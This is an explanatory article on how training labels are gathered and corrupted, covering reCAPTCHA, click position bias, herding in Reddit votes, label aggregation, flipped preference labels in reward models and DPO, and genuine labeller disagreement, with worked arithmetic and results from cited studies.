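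Yong (2008) wrote in *Using our powers for good* that most of the millions of people solving these CAPTCHAs had no idea they were transcribing books. This probably made little difference to the labels, because the task and the correct spelling of each word were the same whether or not a visitor knew about the books.

### Whether image puzzles produced labels

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and in 2012 began replacing one of the two words with photographs of house numbers from Street View. Stevens (2012), in *Google reCAPTCHAs now featuring Street View addresses*, reported that Google called this an experiment and said it used such numbers internally to make Street View more accurate. Google (2014) then announced a system, built with technology from the Street View and reCAPTCHA teams, that read difficult house numbers with 90 per cent accuracy. The announcement did not mention training on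 users' answers. However, Avanesi and Teurlings (2022), in *"I'm Not a Robot," or am I?*, write, citing a 2018 Google page, that the company used data from the first version of reCAPTCHA to improve Street View and train machine learning systems.

Puzzles that ask people to select every picture of a particular object arrived with reCAPTCHA v2 in December 2014. Most visitors only have to tick a box, and the pictures appear when Google's software flags a visitor as a possible program. Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, introduced the puzzles for Google with the example of tapping photos of cats or turkeys. He described them as based on "a classic Computer Vision problem of image labeling", but did not say whether Google would keep the answers as labels.

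Many people have assumed that reCAPTCHA was used to train AI. Williams and Miceli, for example, present it as a way of making users train AI without pay, but they link to a 2007 article about digitising books. The largest figures come from *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2025), which estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA.

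Image puzzles account for less than a quarter of those hours. Searles and colleagues attribute 497 million hours to the distorted text of the first version and 322 million to the second version. They assume that one in five sessions with the second version included an image puzzle, which would make 65.8 billion puzzles. At the 10.4 seconds they measured for each, the puzzles would have taken about 190 million hours.

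The estimate is also rough. It applies a 2010 figure of 100 million puzzles a day to every year from 2009 to 2023. The solving times for the second version come from people, mostly students, who were creating accounts or recovering passwords at one school of a Californian university. Searles and colleagues consider the total a low estimate, since use of reCAPTCHA has probably grown.

Searles and colleagues estimate that the labels were worth between $8.75 billion and $32.3 billion. They count about 250 billion text and image puzzles, assume that each produced a labelled item, and apply a price of $35 to $129 per thousand items. But they did not test whether the image puzzles produced any labels.

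Google denies that they did. In 2024 it told The Register, a technology news site, that the images in these puzzles already have labels and that users' input plays no part in labelling them. This contradicts the valuation, at least for the share that comes from images, but not the estimate of hours, because people can spend a long time on puzzles whose answers Google already has.

Google would need to know some of the answers in any case, to tell whether a visitor had passed. It could also have mixed in unlabeled pictures without visitors noticing, just as the first reCAPTCHA paired a known word with an unknown one, but no public evidence shows that it did. The 2024 statement was in the present tense, so Google's practice over the preceding ten years is less certain.

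Google has since restricted its use of reCAPTCHA data. *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (Sheik, 2026) announced that from 2 April 2026 Google would handle this data on behalf of the websites that use the service. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits that use to providing and maintaining reCAPTCHA and keeping its security effective. Labelling pictures for an unrelated product would not fit those purposes, but the commitment does not address how Google used the data before the change.

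There is strong evidence that people's answers to the text puzzles became transcriptions, and fairly good evidence that some of those answers helped train Google's systems. For the image puzzles, there is only a plausible suspicion, which Google denies, and no one else has the records.

### What a click measures

Search engines can treat clicks on results as labels by assuming that people click on the results that suit them. Clicks are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. Unlike the scanned words in a CAPTCHA, though, they have no correct answer, and no control word shows whether the person is making an effort.

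The main difficulty is position bias. People start at the top of a list and often stop before the end, so a result near the top gets more clicks even if a lower one is better. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes the usual way of modelling this. A user sees a result with a probability that depends on its position, then clicks on it if it seems relevant:

P(click) = P(seen at that position) × P(relevant)

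Suppose a search engine ranks a mediocre page first, where every user sees it, and a better page fifth, where one in five does. Thirty per cent of users would find the mediocre page relevant, and 60 per cent the better one.

| | Mediocre page | Better page |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that a user sees it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Chance that it is relevant to the user | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clicks per showing | 0.30 | 0.12 |
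| Clicks divided by the chance of seeing it | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A model trained on the raw clicks would score the mediocre page two and a half times as high as the better one. Dividing each page's clicks by the chance that a user saw it restores the right order. Each click on the fifth result then counts five times, because only one user in five saw that result. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, and *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), by Thorsten Joachims and colleagues, shows how to use it when training a search engine.

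#### Estimating what people saw

The correction requires knowing how likely people are to see each position, which the clicks alone do not reveal. One common formula, which *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) uses, is

P(seen) = (1 / rank)^η

where η (the Greek letter eta) expresses how severe the bias is. If η is 0, people see everything. If it is 1, a fifth of them see the fifth result, as in the example. If it is 2, only 4 per cent do, and each click there should count 25 times instead of five.

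A search engine can measure position bias directly by shuffling results for a small share of users. If the same page gets half as many clicks in third place as in first, about half as many people see it there. But shuffling gives those users worse results, so researchers have also developed methods that estimate the bias from ordinary click records.

*Unbiased LambdaMART* (2018), which presents one such method, states that the training is reliable if the estimate of position bias is reliable. The estimate does not always have to be exact. In the example, 20 per cent of users see the fifth result, but the better page still scores higher than the mediocre one as long as the engineers' estimate is below 40 per cent. If they estimate 50 per cent, the better page scores only 0.24 (0.12 ÷ 0.5) and stays below the mediocre one. This tolerance helps explain why Joachims and colleagues found their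 method robust when the assumed probabilities were somewhat wrong.

Real click records are harder to work with. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) started with a method that had done best in an earlier comparison, which learns the position bias and the ranking together. The researchers suspected that other distortions in real clicks, including invalid clicks and deliberate attacks, had made its estimates inaccurate. To keep training stable, they calculated fixed weights from the share of clicks at each position. The weights were 1 for the first result, 1.89 for the fifth and 2.51 for the tenth.

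Fixed weights like these are steadier, but they are based on the share of clicks at each position, which mixes two effects. Lower results get fewer clicks partly because fewer people see them and partly because a good search engine puts worse pages there. The researchers included an adjustable factor to make the weights larger or smaller, but a single factor cannot separate the two effects.

#### When the correction fails

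Even perfect estimates don't help with pages that nobody sees. If a search engine shows only 20 results, the page it ranks fortieth gets no clicks, so there is nothing to weight. If one user in 100 sees a result, each click on it counts 100 times, so one accidental click can outweigh dozens of deliberate clicks on other results. These accidents average out over a very large number of searches, but rare searches may never get enough clicks for that to happen.

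The formula also assumes that people click on a page because it is relevant. But they decide whether to click before reading the page, from a title and a few lines of text. Suppose everybody sees two pages about insomnia. One promises a trick that doctors are hiding, and half of the users click on it. The other has sound advice under a dull title, and 30 per cent click on it. Correcting for position bias changes nothing here, because everybody saw both pages, so a model trained on these clicks learns to rank the page promising a trick higher.

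A useful result can also get no clicks. Someone who searches for the boiling point of ethanol and reads the answer in the preview has no reason to open the page, so the click records are the same as if the result had been irrelevant.

### Upvotes and earlier voters

People who vote on a comment have usually had the chance to read it, so an upvote should be better evidence of quality than a click. But voters on many sites can see how others have voted. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how much this matters with an experiment on a news discussion site.

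Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one artificial upvote as soon as they appeared, one artificial downvote, or no artificial vote, as a control. Random assignment made the groups equally good on average, so any later difference in their ratings could be attributed to that first vote.

The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a comment in the control group. The artificially upvoted comments ended up with ratings 25 per cent higher on average. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect, because other users cancelled it out with upvotes. The site did not sort comments by popularity, so a better position on the page cannot explain the result.

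An early upvote may come from a friend of the author or from someone who misread the comment. Herding makes later voters repeat part of that first error, so more votes do not remove it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found herding for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics or general news, so a dataset built from such votes would be more distorted on some subjects than on others.

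#### Turning Reddit scores into preference pairs

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, turns Reddit votes into training data for reward models. It contains about 385,000 preference pairs from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each pair consists of two comments replying to the same question, and the comment with the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes) is treated as the preferred answer. The Reddit comparisons in the RLHFlow collection come from this dataset.

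Early comments have longer to collect votes, so comparing scores directly would favour them. The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. If a reply posted at nine o'clock ends up with 40 points and one posted at noon ends up with 90, the dataset includes the pair, because the noon reply's lead cannot come from a head start. If the scores were reversed, the extra three hours might explain the difference, and the dataset would leave the pair out.

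This rule removes only one advantage. The noon reply may have appeared just as most of the community came online. Reddit also usually shows popular comments first, so a reply that gets a few quick upvotes moves up the page, where more people see it and its score may influence them. Position bias and herding then reinforce each other, and the posting times aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

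Under this rule, the first reply to a question can never be the preferred answer, even if an expert wrote it and it got the highest score, because the preferred answer in each pair is always the later one. Later replies may also share features, such as corrections to earlier replies, that a reward model might learn to favour.

Small differences in score are weak evidence of quality, since a comment with 11 points may be no better than one with 10. The dataset's documentation recommends training on pairs in which one score is more than twice the other. This removes many near ties, but a large lead may also reflect herding.

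The documentation also warns that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one. Suppose someone asks whether they can end a lease early, and a joke about moving out at night gets 200 points while an earlier, correct explanation of the notice period gets 40. The label accurately records what readers did. The joke might have won even if every reader had seen both replies at once with the scores hidden, because people enjoy jokes and few of them needed the legal advice. Correcting for position, timing and herding can only improve the estimate of what people would choose, and a reward model trained on this pair would still learn to score the joke higher.

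## Which labelling mistakes cancel out and which a model learns

When several people label the same item, a developer has to combine their answers into a single label. This step is called aggregation, and the simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose three people mark comments as hostile or harmless, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time.

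Now suppose a tenth of the comments are sarcastic and every labeller misreads them. Each person is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, so they are right on about 89 per cent of the other comments. A majority vote of three gets 96.6 per cent of those right and all of the sarcastic ones wrong, so its overall accuracy is about 87 per cent. Adding more people helps less and less, and the vote's accuracy can never pass 90 per cent.

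| Labellers per comment | Accuracy with independent mistakes | Accuracy if everyone misreads the same tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |

A mistake usually survives a majority vote if most people make it. If 60 per cent of people misread a certain kind of comment, one labeller is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35 per cent of the time, and a vote of eleven only 25 per cent, so paying for more labels makes the results on these comments worse.

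### Estimating who makes which mistakes

A majority vote counts everyone equally, although some labellers are more careful than others. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each person is without knowing any of the correct answers:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for every comment.
2. Compare each person's labels with the provisional answers. Estimate how often that person marks hostile comments as hostile, and how often they mark harmless ones as hostile.
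3. Use these error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for every comment. People who seem to make fewer mistakes now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new answers until they stop changing.

Suppose half the comments are hostile, and the algorithm has estimated that Ana is right 90 per cent of the time and Ben and Carla 60 per cent. Ana labels a comment harmless, and the other two label it hostile. If the comment is harmless, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.144 (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4). If it is hostile, the chance is 0.036 (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6). The first chance is four times the second, so the probability that the comment is harmless is 80 per cent, even though Ana was outvoted.

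The method can also learn from lopsided labellers. If someone marks nearly everything as hostile, their occasional "harmless" is strong evidence.

The algorithm cannot detect errors that most labellers share, because it relies only on their agreement. Suppose ten people label every comment, nine of them misread sarcasm, and nobody makes any other mistake. The provisional answer for each sarcastic comment is wrong by nine votes to one. In step 2, the nine therefore appear perfect, while Ana, who understood the sarcasm, appears to be wrong about all the sarcastic comments, a tenth of the total. Step 3 reduces her influence, and further rounds cannot restore it. To discover that she was right, the client would need some sarcastic gold questions with answers from outside the group.

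### What a model learns from flipped labels

Many preference pairs have only one label, so a majority vote can't correct mistakes in them. Training has a similar effect to voting, though, because the reward model has to find scores that fit many similar pairs at once.

Let η (eta) be the true probability that people prefer answer A to answer B, and suppose that each label then has the same chance ρ (rho) of being flipped by a slip. The recorded labels favour A with probability

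observed = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ

If people prefer A 90 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of the labels flip, the recorded share is 74 per cent (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2). In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.2 points to just over 1. But A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

Random flips still increase the number of labels needed to learn a preference. When the preference is close to even, it takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels to tell which answer is preferred more often, where ρ is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20 per cent, and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

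#### When one kind of mistake is more common

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a more general formula for mistakes that are more common in one direction:

observed = (1 − μ − ν)η + ν

Here μ (mu) is the share of true positives that labellers mark as negative, and ν (nu) is the share of true negatives that they mark as positive. Suppose hurried labellers miss 40 per cent of hostile comments and mark 10 per cent of harmless ones as hostile. The formula becomes 0.5η + 0.1, which is above one half only if η is above 0.8. If 70 per cent of one kind of comment is hostile, only 45 per cent of those comments will be labelled hostile, and a model that picks the more likely label will classify them all as harmless. It will make the same mistake wherever η is between 0.5 and 0.8, however many labels it has.

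The same arithmetic applies to preference pairs. Suppose labellers are told to reward humility, and they flip 40 per cent of the labels that should favour a direct answer and 10 per cent of those that should favour a hedging one. The reward model will then score direct answers higher than hedging ones only if the direct answer is the better choice more than 80 per cent of the time.

#### When mistakes depend on the item

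Flip rates can also vary between pairs. Suppose labellers flip 5 per cent of labels on four-fifths of the pairs and 80 per cent on the other fifth, perhaps because those pairs contain long technical answers that people misjudge. The average is 20 per cent, the same as in the harmless example above. But on the difficult pairs, a true preference of 90 per cent becomes 26 per cent in the labels. If the model can recognise these pairs by their length or subject, it will learn the reversed preference and apply it to new answers of the same kind.

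Smaller shifts matter too if labellers share them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions and exposure to certain material can push many labellers' judgments in the same direction on the same kinds of prompt. It calculates that moving an even preference to 53 per cent would add about 0.12 points to the score gap in an idealised reward model that fits the labels exactly. A shift that small would be hard to notice in any one person's work.

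Some systematic errors are harmless, however. If a labeller rates every answer one point too high, the error disappears when a developer compares that labeller's ratings with each other.

### Memorised mistakes

The formulas describe a model that averages over similar items. Large neural networks can also memorise the label of a single item, including a wrong one. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce them for the whole training set. On new images they did no better than chance, because the labels had no relation to the images.

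A year later, David Rolnick and colleagues found that networks could learn despite a great deal of random error. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 random labels for each correct one, and it still got over 90 per cent of new digits right. This is partly because a hundred random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about ten, so the correct digit ends up with about eleven. That small lead is enough if there are many examples and the errors do not favour any particular wrong answer.

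Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise the exceptions later. Developers can therefore reduce memorisation by stopping training early, and some methods treat items that a model learns slowly as probably mislabelled. But a model learns a systematic error early if the error follows a simple pattern, such as a preference for long answers.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) looked for memorisation in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model is rewarded for matching a stored answer. The researchers replaced some correct answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. With up to 30 per cent of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well on new problems as they did when trained only on correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent wrong.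 Meta's Llama got worse at 50 per cent, although it learned to match the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones. The researchers take this as a sign of memorisation.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its experiments, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and 20 to 30 per cent was enough for a measurable loss. At 50 per cent, several improved training algorithms still did 3.1 to 7.3 per cent worse than the ordinary algorithm did with clean data. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a model can lose measurable accuracy and still perform nearly as well as it would with clean data. Together they give good evidence that this kind of training can tolerate moderate error, but weak evidence that any amount of error is harmless.

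### Reward models trained on corrupted preferences

Researchers usually test how labelling mistakes affect reward models by flipping some of the labels in an existing dataset. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowd workers' choices between answers, and trained two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

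Flipping 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model still got more than 61 per cent of pairs right with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved with 16 per cent of the labels flipped for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one. The formula for random flips predicts this, because the gap between two answers' scores can shrink without changing their order.

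Developers who check only accuracy could therefore overlook the damage. Wu also had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. Wu judged the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures agreement with the dataset, including any mistakes in it. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the chosen answers improved on a random pick, and with 50 per cent flipped they were no better. Yet even the reward model trained on those labels gave its chosen answers higher scores as it had more answers to choose from.

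In the most informative experiment, Wu kept the share of flipped labels at 30 per cent and changed which ones were flipped. When Wu flipped the clearest preferences, the smaller model disagreed with the same model trained on unflipped labels on 23 per cent of pairs. When Wu flipped the closest calls, it disagreed on 40 per cent, almost as many as after flipping half of all labels at random. The formulas do not explain this difference, because they treat each kind of pair separately, whereas a reward model generalises from one kind to another. But the result shows that an average error rate is a poor guide to the damage. It is also worrying, because tired or hurried labellers probably make the most mistakes on close calls.

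*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared random errors with a systematic one-step shift in the ratings. A reward model trained with a quarter of its labels random scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and was still competitive with one trained on the original labels. A model trained on entirely random labels scored 0.532, close to chance. The systematic shift made very little difference, probably because it leaves the order of most answers unchanged. Errors that favour one kind of answer over another are the ones to worry about.

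Language models trained on the flipped preferences may be more fragile than reward models. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10 per cent increase in flipped labels can lead people or automated judges to prefer the trained model's answers 30 per cent less often.

### How many preference labels are wrong

Experiments that flip labels artificially do not show how many labels were already wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) gives estimates for five public datasets.

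| Dataset | What the labels record | Items | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, rated by people and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, rated by people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall quality, rated by GPT-4 | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers' choices between two answers | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit votes | 355,456 | 47.8% |

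The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model confidently predicts a different one. Pan and colleagues divided the number of flagged items by the total, and they give few other details. Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong.

A label can contradict a model's prediction for other reasons. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer and 40 per cent the other, a model will learn to predict the majority's choice, and the program may then flag the minority's labels as errors. *CleanRM*, by Pan and colleagues, illustrates this with two pairs of answers. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 a.m. and one answer wrongly moves it to 2 p.m. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other sympathy. The paper treats practical help as the true preference, so anyone who values sympathy more is counted as a source of noise, although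 there may be no single right answer.

How the researchers prepared the data may also have inflated the two highest estimates. Their reward models judge one answer at a time, and 321,600 is exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF's training set, so the researchers probably split each pair into a "good" answer and a "bad" one. If both answers to a question are poor, the less poor one is labelled "good", and a model that reads it alone will reasonably rate it as bad. This would explain why the two datasets built from comparisons have high estimates while the three built from ratings have low ones.

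Other evidence suggests that 39 per cent is too high for HH-RLHF, at least as a rate of random error. If 39 per cent of the labels were random mistakes, even someone with perfect judgment would agree with only 61 per cent of them, but Wu reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers 63 per cent of the time. However, shared mistakes could have raised that figure, and the 50 people Wu recruited agreed with the existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. The labels are clearly unreliable as a record of what any one person would choose, but these figures don't show how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes and how much from differences of opinion.

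### Noisy labels in training and in testing

Random mistakes in a test set make a model's improvement look smaller than it is, which is a different problem from those caused by mistakes in training data. If a model picks the better answer with probability a, and the test labels flip at random at rate ρ, its measured accuracy is (1 − 2ρ)a + ρ. Suppose 30 per cent of the test labels are wrong and a model's true accuracy improves from 70 to 80 per cent. Its measured accuracy rises only from 58 to 62 per cent, and in a small test that rise could be due to chance.

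An experiment at Meta shows this difference between training and testing. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers took pairs of answers from users' conversations and asked three people to judge independently which answer in each pair was more engaging. They then made three training sets: one with only the pairs on which all three people agreed, one with every label, including conflicting ones, and one with a single randomly chosen label for each pair.

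They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores each answer separately, and a pairwise model reads both answers together. They tested the models on pairs with a single random label and on pairs with a unanimous one.

| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
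| None (before this training) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On the unanimous test, the pointwise models improved by about four percentage points and the pairwise models by five to six. Models trained on a single noisy label per pair improved almost as much as those trained on unanimous labels. On the single-label test, the pointwise models appeared to improve by about one point at most. A developer with only that test might have concluded that the training had failed.

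The result supports spending money on repeated judgments for the test set before the training set. But the unanimous training set was smaller, because it left out every pair on which people disagreed. Each of its cleaner labels may have helped more than a noisy one, with the larger number of noisy labels making up the difference. The unanimous test set also leaves out the pairs on which people disagreed, so it cannot measure which training set was best for those.

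Nie and colleagues limit their conclusion to engagement, which is subjective, and warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Even unanimous labellers can share an error. If all three like a confident tone, they will agree on a confident wrong answer, and both the training set and the test will reward it.

### Training methods that allow for errors

If developers know how often labels flip, they can correct for it during training. Many of these corrections build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model favours the answer that people rejected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for a version called robust DPO as

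corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(label as recorded) − ε × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss and ε (epsilon) is the assumed flip rate. If ε is 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label a weight of −0.33. Averaged over many pairs, the subtraction cancels the contribution of the flipped labels and leaves the loss that clean labels would have given.

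The correction becomes unstable as ε approaches one half, because the denominator approaches zero. The guide suggests that most real labelling has error rates between 5 and 20 per cent. At the 39 per cent estimated for HH-RLHF, the weights would be about 2.8 and −1.8, so each label would affect the model much more, and a poor estimate of ε would do more harm.

The formula also assumes that every label has the same chance of flipping. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when this is false by flipping labels according to features of the answers, such as length, and training a small language model on the result. They compared ordinary DPO with robust DPO and with conservative DPO, which also assumes a single flip rate but treats each label as less than certain. Their own method, flipping-aware DPO, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. The table gives each method's accuracy on clean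 test pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40 per cent of labels flipped, robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO and slightly worse than guessing. It applies the same correction to pairs whose labels are nearly all right as to pairs whose labels are nearly all wrong. Flipping-aware DPO can reverse a label when it estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that the label was flipped.

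But the comparison favours the new method, because the researchers generated the flips from the kind of features it uses to detect them. Its advantage was also smaller when another AI model judged the written answers. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the judge preferred the new method's answers to the starting model's 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 67.1 per cent for conservative DPO. In real data, a method that looks for errors linked to length may also "correct" a sincere preference for short answers.

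Methods designed for randomly flipped labels work better when the flips are random. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, flipped the labels on 10 to 40 per cent of 40,000 preference pairs and compared a standard reward model with one that has to build its scores from a small number of features, which makes it harder to memorise individual labels. With 40 per cent flipped, the second model did about as well as the standard one did with 10 to 20 per cent flipped. Using few features helps against scattered mistakes, but a bias found throughout the dataset could easily be one of the features the model keeps.

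Another approach is to leave out suspicious labels. The method in Pan and colleagues' paper on optimal transport ignores labels that conflict with those of similar answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors are systematic. Then the similar answers are mislabelled in the same way, and the label that conflicts with theirs may be correct, as Ana's was.

In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues address this by estimating flip rates from 5 per cent of the training data, which they set aside with clean labels. They point out that noisy labels alone are generally not enough to work out how the flip rate varies between items. On HelpSteer, the reward model reached an R² of 0.343 with a separate rate for each item, but only 0.100 with one rate for all of them. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. Without any correction, the model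 scored −0.187, worse than predicting the average.

The flips in this experiment were artificial too, and "clean" meant the dataset's original labels. A company would have to get its clean labels from experts or by asking several people about the same item. If those people share the original labellers' leaning, the estimated flip rates will be too low where the labels are wrong, and the correction will leave the error in the model.

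## When labellers disagree and there is no single right answer

Corrections for mislabelled data assume that each item has a right label, but some items don't. Suppose Ana and Ben both label a comment from a football forum, "You people are animals." Ana marks it as hostile and Ben marks it as harmless. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Ben made a slip. He meant to click "hostile" and hit the wrong button.
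- The instructions were unclear. They didn't specify whether insults between rival fans count as hostile.
- The comment is ambiguous. Without the rest of the conversation, "you people" could mean the other team's supporters or an ethnic group.
- Ana and Ben have different values. Both read the comment as abuse aimed at rival fans, but Ben thinks that is acceptable at a football match.

Collecting more labels will correct for one labeller's slip, better instructions can settle what counts as hostile, and showing labellers the whole conversation may remove the ambiguity. None of these will make Ana and Ben agree about how rude football fans should be allowed to be.

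*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates labelling errors from legitimate differences between people. It cites Zhang and co-workers' analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which labellers disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples. Error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

### Telling the causes apart

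One way to test whether accidental clicks explain Ben's disagreements with Ana is to show him the same comments again a few weeks later, since people seldom make the same slip twice. If Ana and Ben each slip at random on 5 per cent of comments, Ben will contradict his own earlier labels on 9.5 per cent (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), and slips will make him disagree with Ana equally often. If he disagrees with her on 30 per cent, most of their disagreement has another cause.

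Repeated labels don't identify that cause. Ben will give the same answer twice whether he tolerates insults or has misunderstood the instructions. Asking for his reasons may help. If he writes that the guidelines only mention threats, the developer can clarify them and see whether he changes his label.

Information about labellers' backgrounds can show whether people from different groups tend to give different labels, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce. But groups can share misunderstandings as well as values. For example, people who learned English as a second language may all miss the same idiom.

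*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines why labellers disagreed in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words they based their choice on. In the test set, the labellers disagreed on 950 posts. On 405 of these (42.6 per cent), they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

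The researchers compared the words highlighted by pairs of people who had labelled these 405 posts differently. For each pair, they divided the number of words that both people highlighted by the number that at least one of them did. This ratio was at least 0.5 for 58.2 per cent of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. People who had barely read a post would be unlikely to overlap this much, so inattention is a poor explanation for most of these disagreements.

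Unclear instructions could still explain the disagreement. Two people who highlight the same slur may agree about how bad it is but disagree about where the labelling guide draws the line between "offensive" and "hateful".

Three labels per post are also too few to tell whether a given disagreement comes from error or from a real difference of opinion. If a post has a clear answer and each labeller is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the three labels will be split 27 per cent of the time. If the wider population is divided 60 to 40 and nobody makes a mistake, the labels will be split 72 per cent of the time and unanimous the other 28 per cent. A two-to-one vote could come from either kind of post. With 100 labels, the two would be easy to tell apart, because about 90 labels would match on the first and about 60 on the second.

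The number of labels per person matters too. If half the labellers choose answer A and half choose answer B, they may all be indifferent, or they may belong to two camps with strong opposing views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that one comparison from each person cannot distinguish these cases, but two can be enough under certain assumptions. If people have firm views, their first choice helps predict their second.

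### Measuring agreement

The share of items on which two people agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 comments as follows.

| | Ben: hostile | Ben: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: hostile | 10 | 5 |
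| Ana: harmless | 10 | 75 |

Ana and Ben agree on 85 of the 100 comments. Ana marks 15 per cent as hostile and Ben 20 per cent, so labelling at random at those rates would produce agreement 71 per cent of the time (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.48. If each had marked half the comments as hostile, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 85 matches would give a kappa of 0.70.

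Kappa does not distinguish between causes of disagreement. Suppose Ben marks all 15 of Ana's hostile comments as hostile, and 15 more that she considers harmless. They still agree on 85 comments, and kappa rises only to 0.58, but Ben is now always the one who marks the disputed comment as hostile. This suggests that Ben has a lower threshold for hostility, not that either labeller is careless.

### Who disagrees with whom

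How much people disagree depends on what they are judging. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked them what they wanted from a language model. On average, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little variation. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, and their answers varied widely.

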